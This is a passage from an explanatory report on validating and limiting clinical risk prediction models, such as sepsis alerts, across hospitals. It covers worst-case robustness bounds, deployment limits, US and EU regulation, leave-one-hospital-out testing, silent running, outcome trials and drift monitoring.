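1. Choose the tolerance from clinical harm or current care.
2. Draw the stability curve with the upper end of its confidence interval.
3. Find the robustness threshold α*.
4. Describe the patients or practices behind the high error.
5. Write the limit in terms the hospital can check.
6. Name who may override it.

### From the curve to a limit

The tolerance is chosen before anyone sees the curve, because someone who has already seen it can pick a tolerance that lets the model pass. In the example with groups A to E, changing the tolerance by two percentage points makes a large difference.

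| Tolerance | α* | Largest permitted increase in any group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 37.5% | 2.7 times |
| 14% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 16% | 22.5% | 4.4 times |

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) list published literature, the standard of care and an existing model's performance as possible sources for such a threshold. If nurses currently screen for sepsis by hand and misjudge 14% of patients, the hospital could set the threshold at 14%. Clinicians who would rather base the threshold on harm can require that net benefit stay above zero in the worst-case subpopulation.

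Current care is an awkward standard because its error rate also depends on the patients. If the nurses also make more errors on group E, their average error will be higher at a hospital with more of those patients. A fixed tolerance of 14% could then reject a model that makes fewer errors than the nurses do. Comparing the model and the nurses on the same patients avoids this.

The figures in the table assume that the curve is known exactly. At a tolerance of 14%, using the upper end of the confidence interval with 10,000 evaluation patients raises α* from 30% to about 34%, which reduces the permitted increase from 3.3 times to 2.9 times. With 1,000 patients, α* rises to about 43% and the permitted increase falls to 2.3 times. A developer with less data therefore gets a tighter limit, which gives it a reason to collect more.

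The next step is to identify which patients account for the high worst-case error. At a share of 30%, the worst-case subpopulation includes group C only to reach the required size, although the group's error is just 8%. Restricting use for everyone in this subpopulation would affect 30% of patients, but only half of them belong to groups with error above the tolerance.

A developer can spot such padding by tracking each group's share of the worst-case subset as the subset shrinks. Group C makes up 15% of all patients and 50% of the worst 30%, but only 25% of the worst 20% and none of the worst 15%. Group E's share keeps rising until it makes up all of the worst 5%. Subbaswamy and colleagues plotted these shares for the 13 groups they found at Johns Hopkins, and those groups became more common as the subset shrank and performance fell.

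The hospital then needs a limit it can check from its own records. The rule "no group more than 3.3 times as common" becomes a cap of 33% of patients for group D and 17% for group E. Here the hospital doesn't have to count any other group, because the error is exactly 14% when D and E are both at their caps and all the remaining patients come from group C.

Staff must also be able to apply the description when the model runs. "Transferred from a nursing facility" works because the hospital knows it on admission. "Sepsis and anemia" doesn't work as a limit on a sepsis model because nobody yet knows who has sepsis. A diagnosis that coders add at discharge also comes too late. If staff can't identify the failing group in time, the developer can use a broader description, such as anemia alone, although it will also include patients for whom the model works.

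A limit on practice is most naturally stated as a rate. Hospital A's doctors ordered lactate for 11% of emergency patients, and the estimated accuracy if that rate doubled roughly matched the accuracy at Hospital B. That evidence could support a limit such as "for emergency departments where doctors order lactate for 11% to 23% of patients". The evidence is thin, and the rate alone doesn't show which patients get the test. But a hospital can count its lactate orders in an afternoon, and a department that starts testing everyone on arrival will know that it is outside the range.

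Finally, someone has to be responsible for exceptions to a limit. A treating doctor can always disregard a score, but overriding a limit means relying on a score for a patient or ward where the evidence doesn't support it. The developer shouldn't have this power, since it gains from wider use. A senior clinician who is accountable for the model could approve each exception, record the reason and set an end date. Stopping the model should be easier than extending its use. When COVID-19 changed what a fever was likely to indicate, Michigan's hospital needed someone who could switch off its sepsis alerts without waiting for a committee.

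### Two hospitals and one limit

Two invented hospitals, North and South, are considering the model. Each has counted its patients but has no outcomes to test the model on.

| Group | Error rate | Evaluation data | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| D | 15% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| E | 30% | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Expected error | | 6.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% |

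At North, group E's share has grown the most, to 2.4 times its share in the evaluation data, which is within the limit of 3.3 times. If the evaluation data held only 1,000 patients, the cautious limit would be 2.3 times and North would be just outside it.

South is outside the limit because group E is five times as common there. The worst-case error for an increase that large is 17%, but the expected error for South's actual mix is 11.6%, well below the tolerance. The worst-case error is higher because it also allows for increases in groups C and D, which are not more common at South.

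So the limit would turn away a hospital where the model should stay within the tolerance. The bound still suits a developer writing one limit for hospitals whose mix it doesn't know. South knows its mix, so it should reweight the error rates directly:

expected error = sum over groups of (share at the hospital × error rate in the group)

For South, this is 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.10 × 15 + 0.25 × 30 = 11.6%.

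Weighting individual patients gives the same result. Each evaluation patient in group E counts five times, because 25% is five times 5%, and each patient in group A counts 0.75 times. Weighting also works when there are too many characteristics for a table. In that case, the developer trains a second model to distinguish the hospital's patients from the evaluation patients. If both datasets are the same size and the second model gives an evaluation patient a 75% chance of coming from the hospital, the odds are 3 to 1 and the patient counts three times.

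Large weights make the estimate less precise because it depends more on fewer people. Dividing the number of patients by the average squared weight gives roughly the equivalent number of unweighted patients. For South, 10,000 evaluation patients are equivalent to about 5,400, compared with about 8,900 for North. The 95% interval for South's error runs from 10.5% to 12.7%. With only 1,000 evaluation patients, 50 of them in group E, it would run from about 8% to 15%, and South couldn't rule out an error above its tolerance.

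Both the bound and the reweighted figure assume that each group's error rate is the same at the new hospital. Suppose it doubles in group D, from 15% to 30%, because the laboratory there measures lactate differently. North's true error is then 10.2% instead of the reweighted estimate of 8.4%, and South's is 13.1% instead of 11.6%. Both true errors are still within the tolerance because only 10% to 12% of each hospital's patients are in group D.

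A third hospital could be within the limit and still have an error rate above the tolerance. Say its groups A to E make up 25, 20, 15, 30 and 10% of patients. No group is more than three times as common as in the evaluation data, so the hospital is within the limit. The worst-case bound for a threefold increase is 13%, and direct reweighting gives an estimate of 10%. But if the model's error in group D is double what it was in the evaluation data, the hospital's true error is 14.5%, which is above the estimate, the bound and the tolerance. Only outcomes from the hospital's own patients can reveal this, so a hospital within the limit still has to test the model locally.

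### Forms a limit can take

| Form | Example | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded patients | No scores for group E | Staff can identify the failing group in time | Those patients lose any benefit |
| Excluded settings | Emergency departments only | The data contain no patients like those elsewhere | Also removes the model from patients it suits |
| Condition on practice | Lactate orders for 11% to 23% of patients | The error depends on how clinicians work | Practice can drift after installation |
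| Warning | A note beside each score in group E | The evidence of failure is weak | Busy staff may ignore it |
| Human review | A doctor confirms every alert | Most errors are false alerts | Doesn't find the cases the model missed |
| No deployment | The model stays off | The average error is above the tolerance, or nobody can describe the failing patients | Everyone loses any benefit |

Excluding patients and excluding hospitals are partly substitutes. If the model is not used for group E, its average error among the remaining 95% of evaluation patients is 4.9%. For these patients, α* is about 12%, and the permitted increase rises from 3.3 times to about 8 times. South could then use the model for three quarters of its patients, with an expected error of 5.5%. Excluding South entirely would protect the same group E patients, but the hospital could no longer use the model for its other patients.

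Some settings have to be excluded whatever the curve looks like. A model tested only on emergency patients should be used only in emergency departments until someone tests it elsewhere. The restriction reflects a lack of evidence, so new data could lift it without any change to the model.

How much human review helps depends on the kind of error the model makes. Suppose the model is wrong about 30 of every 100 patients in group E, with 20 missed cases and 10 false alerts. A doctor who reviews every alert can correct at most the 10 false alerts. To catch the 20 missed cases, someone must also examine patients who set off no alert, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If doctors have learned to trust the absence of an alert, they may examine those patients less closely than they did before.

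Leaving the model off is the right choice when even its average error exceeds the tolerance. A very large α* can lead to the same decision. Li and colleagues describe a model with a large α* as brittle even for majority subpopulations. At an α* of 60%, no group could be more than 1.7 times as common as in the evaluation data, and few hospitals would be sure of meeting and continuing to meet that condition. If the developer thinks more data or retraining will repair the model, delaying deployment may be better than deploying it with a complicated list of exceptions.

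### Leaving patients out

The case for caution is strongest where a wrong score changes what doctors do. A low score can reassure a doctor who would otherwise have ordered a blood culture, so the patient can end up worse off than without the model. The error estimate for a small group is also uncertain and may well be too low. Excluding a group from the model's use is easy to reverse once there is better evidence, but the harm from a missed case of sepsis may be permanent.

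Excluding a group may do harm, because its patients still need care and doctors may judge them less accurately without the model. South has 250 patients from group E in every 1,000, and the model misjudges 75 of them, or 30%. If South's doctors would misjudge 40% without the model, excluding the group would lead to 100 errors, 25 more than before. If they would misjudge 20%, exclusion would lead to 50 errors, 25 fewer than before. The model's error rate alone therefore can't justify exclusion. The decision also depends on how well doctors do without the model, which few hospitals have measured. If the group's outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, exclusion may also withdraw accurate scores.

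Exclusion can also make the evaluation look better without helping anyone in the excluded group, as when dropping group E cut the average error and more than doubled the permitted increase. Li and colleagues connect worst-case risk to the philosopher John Rawls's argument that social arrangements should be judged by how the worst-off group fares. They treat a model's loss as something distributed among people. On that view, an exclusion should be judged by what happens to group E afterwards, and the improved average among everyone else doesn't count in its favour.

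A limit on use can also repeat an earlier exclusion, since groups are often small in medical data because researchers didn't recruit them. Li and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% for non-white participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute. A model trained on such data will tend to do worse for the underrepresented groups. Excluding them from its use can prolong the problem, because a hospital that never scores these patients has less reason to find out whether the model could serve them.

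Neither argument holds in every case, but together they support a sensible default. If the evaluation data contain nobody like the patient, the hospital should withhold the score, since there is no estimate to weigh against the doctor's judgement. It should also exclude a group if data from new patients confirm the high error and doctors are known to do better alone. If nobody knows how well doctors do alone, the hospital can't tell whether exclusion would help. Showing the score with the group's own error rate, and requiring a doctor to examine the patient whether or not there is an alert, keeps most of the benefit while the hospital finds out. This takes staff time, which may be the real reason a hospital prefers exclusion, and the hospital should say so if it is.

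### What the rules require

In the United States, the most specific duty to state a model's limits ends on December 28, 2026. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

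ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the information that the duty covers for predictive tools. The list includes the intended patients and users, and whether the tool is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical decisions. It also has a category called "cautioned out-of-scope use", which covers the tasks, situations and populations for which users should avoid the tool, along with known risks, inappropriate settings and known limitations. A limit such as "not for group E" would fit in this category. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the full set of disclosures to a nutrition label.

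On October 28, ONC published the final rule removing the duty, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the rule ends the requirements to support these disclosures, to let users view and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers had an interest in reporting this, since they bore the cost. But if they're right, that is also a reason not to rely on written warnings to keep patients safe. Software can instead enforce a limit by withholding the score, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning.

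Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC has left open a return to AI oversight in a later rule. Meanwhile, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and advises health care providers to review theirs. A hospital buying a sepsis model could do South's calculation itself if its contract required the vendor to supply the error rate in each group, the number of evaluation patients behind each rate, and the variables used to define the groups.

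National Law Review mentions other US duties that remain, including FDA requirements, where they apply, and laws against discrimination. Discrimination laws matter for limits on use because a rule that withholds a model from patients by age or disability may need a better justification than a high average loss.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software is less settled. In January 2025 the agency published a draft that covers a device's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025). It recommends what developers should include when they apply to market a device, and how they should design, deploy and maintain it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The draft also recommends analysing performance in subgroups and describing known limitations in the labelling. FDA guidance doesn't bind developers, even when it is final.

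FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes the final version on its "B-list" of guidance the agency intends to publish "as resources permit" in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. It appears that the final version was not published that year, so the draft remains the best indication of what the agency wants.

The European Union's AI Act sets firmer duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow those instructions when using the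 system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The hospital would therefore have to follow any limit on use written into the instructions.

None of these duties applies yet to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Most software that helps diagnose sepsis would fall into that category. The Act lists emergency triage systems among the uses with the earlier date, so a developer who sells a sepsis model for triage should check which date applies. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions to state contraindications and limitations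 of use.

None of these rules requires a worst-case estimate. ONC's list calls for known limitations, the FDA draft calls for subgroup results, and the AI Act calls for performance in particular groups. A developer can satisfy all three by testing only groups that it names itself, and it breaks no rule if it never looks for other groups and leaves them out of the instructions. A worst-case estimate could still supply evidence for any of the three, and the FDA at least knows the method, because Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote their 2024 study with FDA staff.

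## What evidence is needed before a hospital relies on the estimate?

A hospital has to check separately that the model works on its patients and that the model would do no worse than the worst-case estimate if patients or practice changed. A sepsis model can do well at a new hospital even when its worst-case risk estimate is far too low, because that hospital treats patients whose outcomes are easy to predict. An estimate can also be accurate for a model that performs too poorly to use.

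One hospital with enough patients can externally validate the model. But testing the estimate takes many hospitals, because each provides only one comparison between the predicted limit and the actual error. The match at Hospital B was one such comparison.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Suppose a developer has patients with known outcomes from 12 hospitals. The estimate could be tested like this:

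1. Write down the loss, the shifting variables W, the fixed variables Z, the share α and the type of regression before looking at any results.
2. Leave out one hospital. Estimate the worst-case risk from the other 11, and take the upper end of its confidence interval as the bound.
3. Measure the model's average loss at the left-out hospital and compare it with the bound.
4. Check whether α covers that hospital, which means that no kind of patient is more than 1/α times as common there as in the other 11.
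5. Reweight the patients from the other 11 to match the left-out hospital's mix, which gives the loss to expect if only the mix differs.
6. Repeat for every hospital and count how many stay within the bound.

The model must not have been trained on data from the left-out hospital. If the developer trained it on all 12 hospitals, they have to retrain it without the left-out hospital in each round, and the test then evaluates the training procedure more than the finished model.

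Step 1 stops the developer from choosing W and α to fit the results. The share α can differ between hospitals, as long as the developer fixes the rule for choosing it in advance and the rule uses no outcomes. Matching α to each hospital's rate of lactate testing, as in the Hospital B comparison, would qualify.

Steps 4 and 5 show why a hospital exceeded the bound. The invented results below use groups A to E and an α of 30%. The bound is therefore 14% (ignoring sampling error), and no group may be more than 3.3 times as common. For simplicity, the remaining hospitals look the same in every round.

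| Left-out hospital | Largest increase in any group | Expected error for its mix | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 8.4% | 9% | Within the bound |
| 2 | 8 times | 15% | 15% | Above it because of the patient mix |
| 3 | 3 times | 10% | 16% | Above it because errors within groups rose |
| 4 | 5 times | 11.6% | 12% | Within the bound, but α didn't cover the mix |

Hospital 2 had too many patients from group E for an α of 30%. An α of 12.5% would have covered it, with a bound of 21%. At hospital 3, the model makes more mistakes on the same kinds of patient, and lowering α wouldn't fix that. The developer should look there for a different laboratory method, a different definition of sepsis, or a characteristic missing from W. Hospital 4 shouldn't count as a success, because the estimate didn't cover its mix of patients. The estimate therefore covered only hospitals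 1 and 3, and was right only about hospital 1.

If the estimate holds some variables fixed, the developer should reweight in two stages, first to the left-out hospital's distribution of Z and then to its distribution of W. Otherwise the effect of a higher sepsis rate, as at Hospital B, can be mistaken for an effect of testing habits.

A hospital's observed error can also exceed the bound by chance. If the true error is 13% and the hospital has 500 patients, the observed error will exceed 14% about a quarter of the time. It would be fairer to classify hospitals as clearly within the bound, clearly above it, or too close to the bound to tell.

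Even if α covers all 12 hospitals and they all stay within their bounds, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 hospitals with no failures. Both figures assume that the rounds are independent, but they aren't, because any two rounds share data from ten hospitals. If all the hospitals belong to one network, the result may not hold outside it.

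A bound can pass this test by being uselessly high, so it needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline is the highest error at any of the other hospitals. In a leave-one-out test, this baseline is too low only for the hospital with the highest error of all, unless there is a tie. The worst-case estimate is worth its extra complexity if it is at least as high as that hospital's error, without being much higher than the baseline at the other hospitals.

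Some existing datasets would allow a small version of the test. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They left single hospitals out of the training data, but they did this to find the best way to train the model and didn't calculate a worst-case bound. Even if the test were passed at all seven hospitals, the failure rate could still be as high as 35% (one-sided 95% confidence limit).

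### Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

The hospital has to test the model on its own past patients, whatever the estimate is. For this test, the number of patients who had the condition matters more than the total number of patients. With 100 sepsis cases, a hospital can measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. If 2% of encounters involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 5,000 encounters to get 100 cases.

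The groups behind the worst case need far more data. For the worst 5% of patients, the earlier calculation gave a required evaluation set of roughly 77,000 patients. A good overall result therefore isn't a reason to lift a deployment limit on a small group. Several hospitals could pool their cases from that group, and the limit should stay until they do.

Past records can also mislead because they include information that arrived after the model would have made its prediction. For example, a laboratory result may carry the time of the blood draw even though it arrived two hours later. The next step is to run the model silently, scoring current patients without showing the scores to anyone treating them. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that predicts death in hospital, both prospectively and on past records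 from several sites, with 75,247 hospitalizations in all, and found that it ranked patients well.

Silent running can reveal faults in the software around the model. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a network of 21 hospitals, moved its deterioration model from an external server to other servers and then into its electronic health record system. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the predicted risks stayed the same but the threshold shown to nurses changed. Kaiser's staff knew about the change. A hospital that didn't know could alert on the wrong patients, even if its model had passed every earlier test.

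The silent period is also the last chance to measure accuracy before staff begin preventing the deteriorations that the model predicts. Patients get no help from correct alerts during this period, so the hospital should work out beforehand how long it must last. With 20,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 2% of them, collecting 100 cases takes about three months.

The hospital can use the same months to compare the model with current care. For each patient with sepsis, it can record whether the model's alert came before treatment began. Suppose the model alerts on 60 of 100 cases, but doctors had already begun treating 45 of those 60. Only the other 15 could have benefited from the alert. If none of those 15 belongs to the groups in which the model performs worst, those groups would be exposed to its errors without benefiting from it, even though the overall comparison favours the model.

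### Do patients do better?

An accurate alert helps only if someone responds to it in a way that changes what happens to the patient. Kaiser's deterioration system, the advance alert monitor, is a good example of how to study whether this happens. The Johns Hopkins model in the AFISP study imitated this system.

The model is a logistic regression that updates every hour. Kaiser's researchers built it from 649,418 hospitalizations between 2010 and 2013, of which 19,153 involved a deterioration. An alert means the patient has an estimated risk of at least 8% of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours. The model's AUROC is 0.82. At the 8% threshold, its sensitivity is 49%, and it raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

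Ward staff don't see the scores. Specially trained nurses watch the alerts remotely, review the patient's chart and call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who can then start a rescue plan, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. Rapid-response nurses are on duty 24 hours a day and have no regular patients.

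After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme at the other 19 in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients who reached it at hospitals that hadn't started it yet. For the second group, they worked out afterwards when the alerts would have sounded. The comparison also included patients from the year before the rollout.

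Of 548,838 hospitalizations outside intensive care, 43,949 reached the threshold, 15,487 of them with the programme running. According to Kaiser Permanente (2020), the unadjusted death rates within 30 days of an alert were 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without it, a reduction of about 23%. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, other conditions, hospital and changes over time, the reduction was 16% (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), so more than a quarter of the apparent benefit disappeared. If the programme caused the remaining reduction, it prevented about three deaths for every 100 patients who reached the threshold.

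The design is strong for a hospital programme, but it was only partly randomized. Kaiser randomized the order of only the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and deteriorations. It scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when its implementation teams were free. Patients treated under the programme were admitted later on average, so some of the benefit could come from other improvements in care that the adjustment for time missed.

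The study tested the alerts, the remote nurses and the rapid-response teams together, so a hospital that bought only the software couldn't expect the same result. Kaiser's hospitals share a record system, and the model was developed on data from their earlier patients, so the study isn't evidence that the model would work elsewhere. The confidence interval doesn't account for how results might differ at other hospitals, because it was calculated by resampling patients within the 19 hospitals rather than resampling the hospitals themselves.

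An average benefit also doesn't show that patients in the worst-case subpopulation benefited. In the Johns Hopkins imitation, AUROC was lowest for patients with anemia and lung disease. Suppose a group like that made up 5% of the patients who reached Kaiser's threshold and had the same relative risk of 0.84. The confidence interval for that group would run from about 0.61 to 1.16, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm. To settle this, researchers would have to specify the group before the trial and recruit many more patients from it.

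Other alert systems have a mixed record. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* pooled 12 studies with 38,644 patients and found no statistically significant difference in death rates, which were 15.7% with alerts and 16.7% without (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found six studies of deterioration alerts that reported in-hospital deaths. Deaths fell in four, but significantly in only one. Two research groups also reported significant falls in 30-day deaths.

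Weak study designs can make alerts look more effective than they are. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients who set off an alert. Staff reassessed or treated about half of them within 24 hours. The cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% in that group and 2.07% among the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone responded might well be counted among the rest, and staff may have had reasons for not acting on some very sick patients. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but this can't remove either problem completely.

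A hospital group that plans to introduce a model in stages can get better evidence with little extra work by randomizing the order in which its hospitals or wards start using it. It should also track patients who don't trigger an alert, since attention to alerted patients might take care away from them. Escobar and colleagues included a comparison of patients without alerts in their study.

### Monitoring a model in use

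Every test so far describes the hospital at the time of the test. After the model goes live, the hospital can check whether it still meets the deployment limit by counting patients and test orders, without outcome data. For example, if the limit caps group E at 17% of patients, the hospital compares the group's current share with 17%.

How often to check depends on the number of patients. Suppose group E's true share stays at 15%. With 200 patients a week, the weekly share will exceed 17% by chance about once every five weeks. With 1,000 patients a month, the monthly share will exceed 17% by chance about once every two years. Checking weekly finds a real change sooner, but staff may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

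Counting the groups in W can miss changes in everything else. Subasri and colleagues looked for shifts more broadly by passing earlier and newer patients through a neural network and testing whether its outputs had the same distribution in both. They found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and in patients who came from nursing homes. At one hospital they also found shifts when doctors began ordering fewer of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. (The study is inconsistent about which test declined first.)

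The changes in testing worsened the model's performance in some patient groups by amounts that an average might hide. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, with the BNP change, by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. A worst-case estimate with test ordering in W is supposed to cover this kind of change in practice, and the records from seven hospitals would be a good way to check such an estimate.

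The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, perhaps because the switch hardly affected the network's outputs. It also found no shift from COVID-19 over the whole period, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it compared patients in 14-day windows. A detected shift also doesn't prove harm, because the model can work equally well for earlier and new patients even when the two groups differ a great deal.

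Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the detector found a shift, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model alone. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or lower, but the original model scored about 0.8 in most of the diagnosis groups they describe. The developer would also have to redo the worst-case estimate after retraining, as after any repair, because retraining can make a model worse for some patients. In the same study, tuning a model on more and more data from community hospitals made it steadily worse at academic ones.

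The choice of performance measure also matters in monitoring. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers six models, one for each of three conditions at each of two hospitals. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, but calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at the German community hospital, and slightly for the sepsis model at the specialist heart and diabetes centre. Calibration stayed stable for the kidney injury models at both hospitals.

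The researchers checked whether calibration for kidney injury looked stable only because the condition was more common and had more data. When they reduced the sample size and the number of cases, calibration still didn't shift. They suspect the difference comes from how the outcomes were labeled. Sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which change with coding habits, while kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based largely on laboratory values. If they are right, a monitoring system could raise an alarm about the model when only the coding had changed.

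False alerts rose for all three conditions at the community hospital, probably because patients' records had grown longer and gave the models more to react to. The rise began before the pandemic. At the heart centre, false alerts stayed level and the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's monitoring, even for models that the same team built in the same way. (These were simulations on past data, and none of the models was in live use during the study.)

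A hospital may be able to tell from patient data alone when a model is likely to perform worse. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied 239,246 admissions to one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. For each year, they trained models to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on all 12 years. Separately, they grouped the years by how similar the patient data were. Both the patient data and the models' performance split into an earlier and a later period, at nearly the same point. Models trained in one period did worse in the other.

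Fernández-Narro and colleagues call such analysis a potential early indicator, but their result is weaker than that suggests. The main cause of the change they found was a national switch from one set of diagnosis codes to another, which hospitals knew about in advance. Their significance test treats 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so any two things that changed once at about the same time would appear to be linked. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with three-year periods, but nobody used the method to raise an alarm before a model got worse. They also needed to know who had died to look for changes in how the codes related to death.

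A hospital also needs a regular sample of patients with known outcomes and a rule for acting on the results. For example, staff might check 300 randomly chosen patients a month against a tolerance of 14%.

| Rule | Chance of pausing in a month if true error is 12% | Chance of pausing in a month if true error is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the observed error is above 14% | About 14% | About 96% |
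| Pause if the whole 95% interval is above 14% | Less than 0.1% | About 43% |

The first rule pauses a sound model once or twice a year, while the second leaves a failing model running in more than half of months. The first seems better for sepsis if staff can easily return to their previous way of screening. If pausing the model would leave patients with no screening, the hospital could make false pauses rarer by checking more patients each month.

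The hospital should stop using the model without waiting for a sample after events such as a new laboratory method for an input the model depends on, a changed definition of the outcome, or a clear shift in the patient mix beyond the deployment limit. It can return the model to silent running while it collects the evidence needed to restart. If only one group has grown too large, stopping the scores for that group may be enough.

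### What the reporting and appraisal standards ask

A hospital that reads a validation study before buying a model can use two general standards. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging whether a study is sound and whether its model suits the reader's purpose. Its intended users include health professionals deciding whether to buy or use a model.

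| | TRIPOD+AI asks for | PROBAST+AI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The number and location of centres, and any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | Whether the patients are representative and match the intended use |
| Sample size | An explanation of how the researchers arrived at it and why it is enough | Whether there is evidence that it was reasonable |
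| Subgroups | Performance with confidence intervals in key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones | No separate question in its main list, although fairness runs through the tool |
| Differences between hospitals | How the researchers handled them, and the results if they examined them | No separate question |
| Performance | All the measures used and the reasons for them | Whether the evaluation was appropriate, for example in calibration, discrimination and net benefit |

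Some of these items would reveal failures described earlier. For example, a study of Epic's sepsis model that followed TRIPOD+AI would have to state that its definition of sepsis differed from the one used to develop the model. Neither checklist sets a minimum number of cases, and Collins and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report research, not how to do it.

Neither checklist mentions worst-case estimates, and, as with the legal rules, a study can satisfy both by testing only groups that its researchers name. Both checklists also focus on whether the evaluation data represent the population in which the model will be used. They hardly cover hospitals that the data don't represent, which are the ones a worst-case estimate is for.

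A developer can still report an estimate under the existing items on performance measures and limitations. To judge it, a reader would need the confidence interval and the number of patients and cases in the worst-case subpopulation. The reader would also need to know the loss, W, Z, α and the type of regression, and whether the developer fixed these before seeing the results. A published, dated protocol would show this, and TRIPOD+AI already asks researchers to point to their protocol if they have one.

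### A checklist before and after launch

| Evidence | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Loss, tolerance, W, Z and α written down in advance | The developer adjusts the choices until the model passes |
| A leave-one-hospital-out test, compared with a simple forecast | The bound is too low, or too high to be useful |
| A cause for every hospital above its bound | The developer lowers α when the real problem is a laboratory method or a definition |
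| External validation with enough cases, overall and in the worst groups | The model's accuracy doesn't carry over to the hospital |
| Silent running on live data | Inputs arrive late or altered, or staff get more alerts than they can answer |
| Comparison with current care on the same patients | The alerts concern patients whom staff are already treating |
| A staged launch in random order, with deaths and other outcomes recorded | The alerts are accurate but patients do no better |
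| Regular counts of patient groups and test orders | The hospital drifts outside the deployment limit |
| A regular sample of patients with known outcomes | The disease or its coding changes in a way the inputs don't reveal |
| A written stopping rule and a named person to apply it | The model keeps running while people argue about the evidence |
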